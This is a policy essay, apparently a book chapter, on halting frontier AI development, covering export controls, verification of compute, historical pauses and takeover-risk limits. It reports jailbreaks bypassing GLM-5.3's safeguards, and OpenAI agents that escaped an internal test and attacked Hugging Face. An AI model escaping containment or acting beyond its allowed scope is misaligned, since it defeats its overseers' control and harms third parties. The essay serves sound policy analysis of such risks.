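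Anthropic's *2028* paper argues that the lead should be extended because a close race would pressure companies to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It also argues that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It says tighter controls on chip exports and on distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures because they would hold back its competitors.

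The two positions are partly compatible. A longer lead would also allow a longer pause, so someone who wants to stop for a year could support export controls. The two sides disagree mainly about whether American restraint or American strength is more likely to bring China to an agreement, and about how soon the United States should use the time its lead provides.

The test moratorium gives some support to each side. The Soviet Union stopped testing first, in March 1958, and by August the United States had offered to stop too. But American restraint in 1960 and 1961 did not produce a treaty, and the Soviet Union used the time to prepare new tests. Resuming after a failed pause might be easier for AI companies than it was for the weapons laboratories, because the companies could keep their staff and computers busy serving customers.

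US antitrust law makes it harder for companies to pause together because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. A good motive may not be an adequate defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A company may pause on its own, as Anthropic did, and Congress could require every company to pause. Rival developers who agreed to pause without legal protection would be taking a legal risk, though a court might eventually accept a narrow safety agreement.

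### Copies, chips and data centers

Regulators could ground every 737 MAX because each one had a registered owner. Model weights are a computer file, and a thief can take a copy without removing the original. The thief could then run the model in another country without the developer knowing where it was.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can also remove its safeguards, though sometimes they barely need to because the safeguards are easy to bypass. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tried simple ways of getting around GLM-5.3's safeguards and succeeded between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests.

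A halt can still be useful if it misses some copies. The secret stock trading in New Street in 1914 did little harm because it was small. But less than six gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, although the FDA recovered nearly all the rest. For AI, the usefulness of an incomplete halt depends on how much damage one copy can do. A single copy that could guide someone through making a biological weapon would be very dangerous. If a model were dangerous only when thousands of copies worked together, a thief would also need a great many chips to do harm with it.

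AI most resembles nuclear technology in its reliance on chips. Only a few companies, mostly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, can make the most advanced chips or the equipment to produce them. Anthropic cites an estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4 percent of the total computing power of those made by Nvidia, the leading American designer. Training a frontier model also takes large data centers, which need so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide.

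Running a model takes far less equipment than training one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. Governments that controlled chips could therefore stop the training of new frontier models much more easily than the use of models already downloaded.

A pause would also require verifying that training had stopped. For a pause within the United States, AI Futures Project suggests making companies use all of their chips to serve customers. Auditors with the same access as employees would check that no chips were being used for training. Companies would also have to promise not to train on their customers' data or buy data generated by AI, because they could otherwise prepare for the next model while appearing to comply.

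A pause between countries would need stronger checks, because a government can hide more than a company can. Each side would have to know where the other's chips were and how they were being used. Possible tools include devices that monitor the connections inside a data center, and hardware changes that allow chips to run models but not train them. Neither is ready for this use. The AI Futures Project warns that without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while.

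The test ban talks suggest that better equipment would not settle the matter. According to Burr and Montford, American officials usually wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union would usually accept only three. By early 1963, Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but the two sides still could not agree. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered "we were in a relatively weak position." A government behind in AI might refuse inspections for the same reason, and one that was ahead might fear that inspectors would steal its methods.

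In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. It left out underground tests, which were the hardest to distinguish from earthquakes. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but the superpowers kept developing weapons through underground tests. An AI agreement that covered only large training runs in known data centers might have a similar weakness, since companies could keep improving their methods in smaller experiments.

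### What cannot be recalled

A manufacturer can at least try to recall a dangerous medicine, but nobody can make researchers forget a published method, such as those in the 2012 bird flu papers, or delete every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

Even if a developer never publishes its model, somebody else may release a similar one. In Anthropic's tests, other models could already reproduce the demonstration that led to the order against Fable 5.

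In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without human help. By September, GLM-5.3 was available for download, and Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that it also had strong abilities of this kind. They were assessing a competitor's product, but Barry independently measured a gap of six to seven months, which is consistent with their account.

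Attacks of this kind are also becoming affordable. In October, Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

Nuclear weapons show that a technology does not always spread when knowledge of it does. In March 1963, Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, although the basic physics has been public for decades. Bomb makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can control, and treaties and alliances have persuaded many countries not to try. The comparison works fairly well for published methods of training AI, because a developer still needs an enormous number of chips to use them. It works badly for published model weights, because the expensive training is already done.

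Delaying the spread of an ability can still help. The organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers could download a comparable model. Biologists similarly used their 1974 pause to plan safer experiments. For AI, the useful period may last only until another developer publishes a model as capable, which in this case took about five months. The Firefox attacks also show that users need to install a fix before someone uses it to work out how to attack them.

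### Danger before anything is released

Regulators usually ordered the older halts after the public could see that something had gone wrong. But an AI accident could begin inside a developer's offices, with a model that no outsider has used. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an internal test.

The biologists who paused their work in 1974 were also worried about something escaping from a laboratory, and nobody had yet been hurt. But their methods were public, so scientists elsewhere could judge the danger for themselves. Outsiders know much less about an unreleased AI model.

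AI Futures Project argues that investigating after an accident is not enough if one failure could be irreversible. It proposes that several independent assessors estimate the danger at each company in advance and that the government set a limit. Its illustrative limit allows each of three companies an average 1 percent chance per month of causing an AI takeover, in which people permanently lose control. It admits that this is enormously high. By comparison, the FAA allows no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure for each hour an airplane flies.

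The aviation limit is based on long experience of how aircraft parts fail. AI takeovers have no comparable record, so two careful assessors could reach very different estimates, and a company would prefer the lower one. A halt that depended on such an estimate would be easy to dispute.

A simpler rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. No one would need to estimate the probability of a takeover. Companies would also have a reason to release new models to the public before using them to build better ones, so outsiders would have more chance to notice problems. Auditors would still have to decide what counted as AI research, and a model could still be dangerous during training or testing.

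### Rushing to finish before a pause

People who expect a halt can rush to do what it is meant to stop, as some researchers have found with stock market circuit breakers. The burst of nuclear tests before the testing halt began on October 31, 1958 is an even closer parallel. AI developers who expected a pause could start a training run early, generate data for later use or buy more chips.

Developers can also shorten the delay a pause causes by buying chips while they wait. Suppose a six-month pause begins just as a developer is about to start a four-month training run. If the developer doubles its computing power during the pause, it can then finish the run in two months. It completes the model eight months after the pause began instead of four, so the six-month pause has delayed the model by only four months.

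AI Futures Project calls such unused computing power "dry tinder" because it could allow very rapid progress if an agreement collapsed. Limiting new chips during the pause would reduce this problem, but companies would have to idle factories or sell the chips for other uses. For an agreement with China, the group has proposed a more drastic safeguard, "mutually assured compute destruction," in which both countries could lose their chips.

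A government can prevent a last-minute rush at home by giving little notice. Roosevelt closed the banks at 1 a.m., and the FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX took effect immediately. An international pause is harder to arrange without warning, since the countries have to negotiate first. They could agree to freeze the largest training runs while they negotiated, but they would first have to agree on how to check compliance with the freeze.
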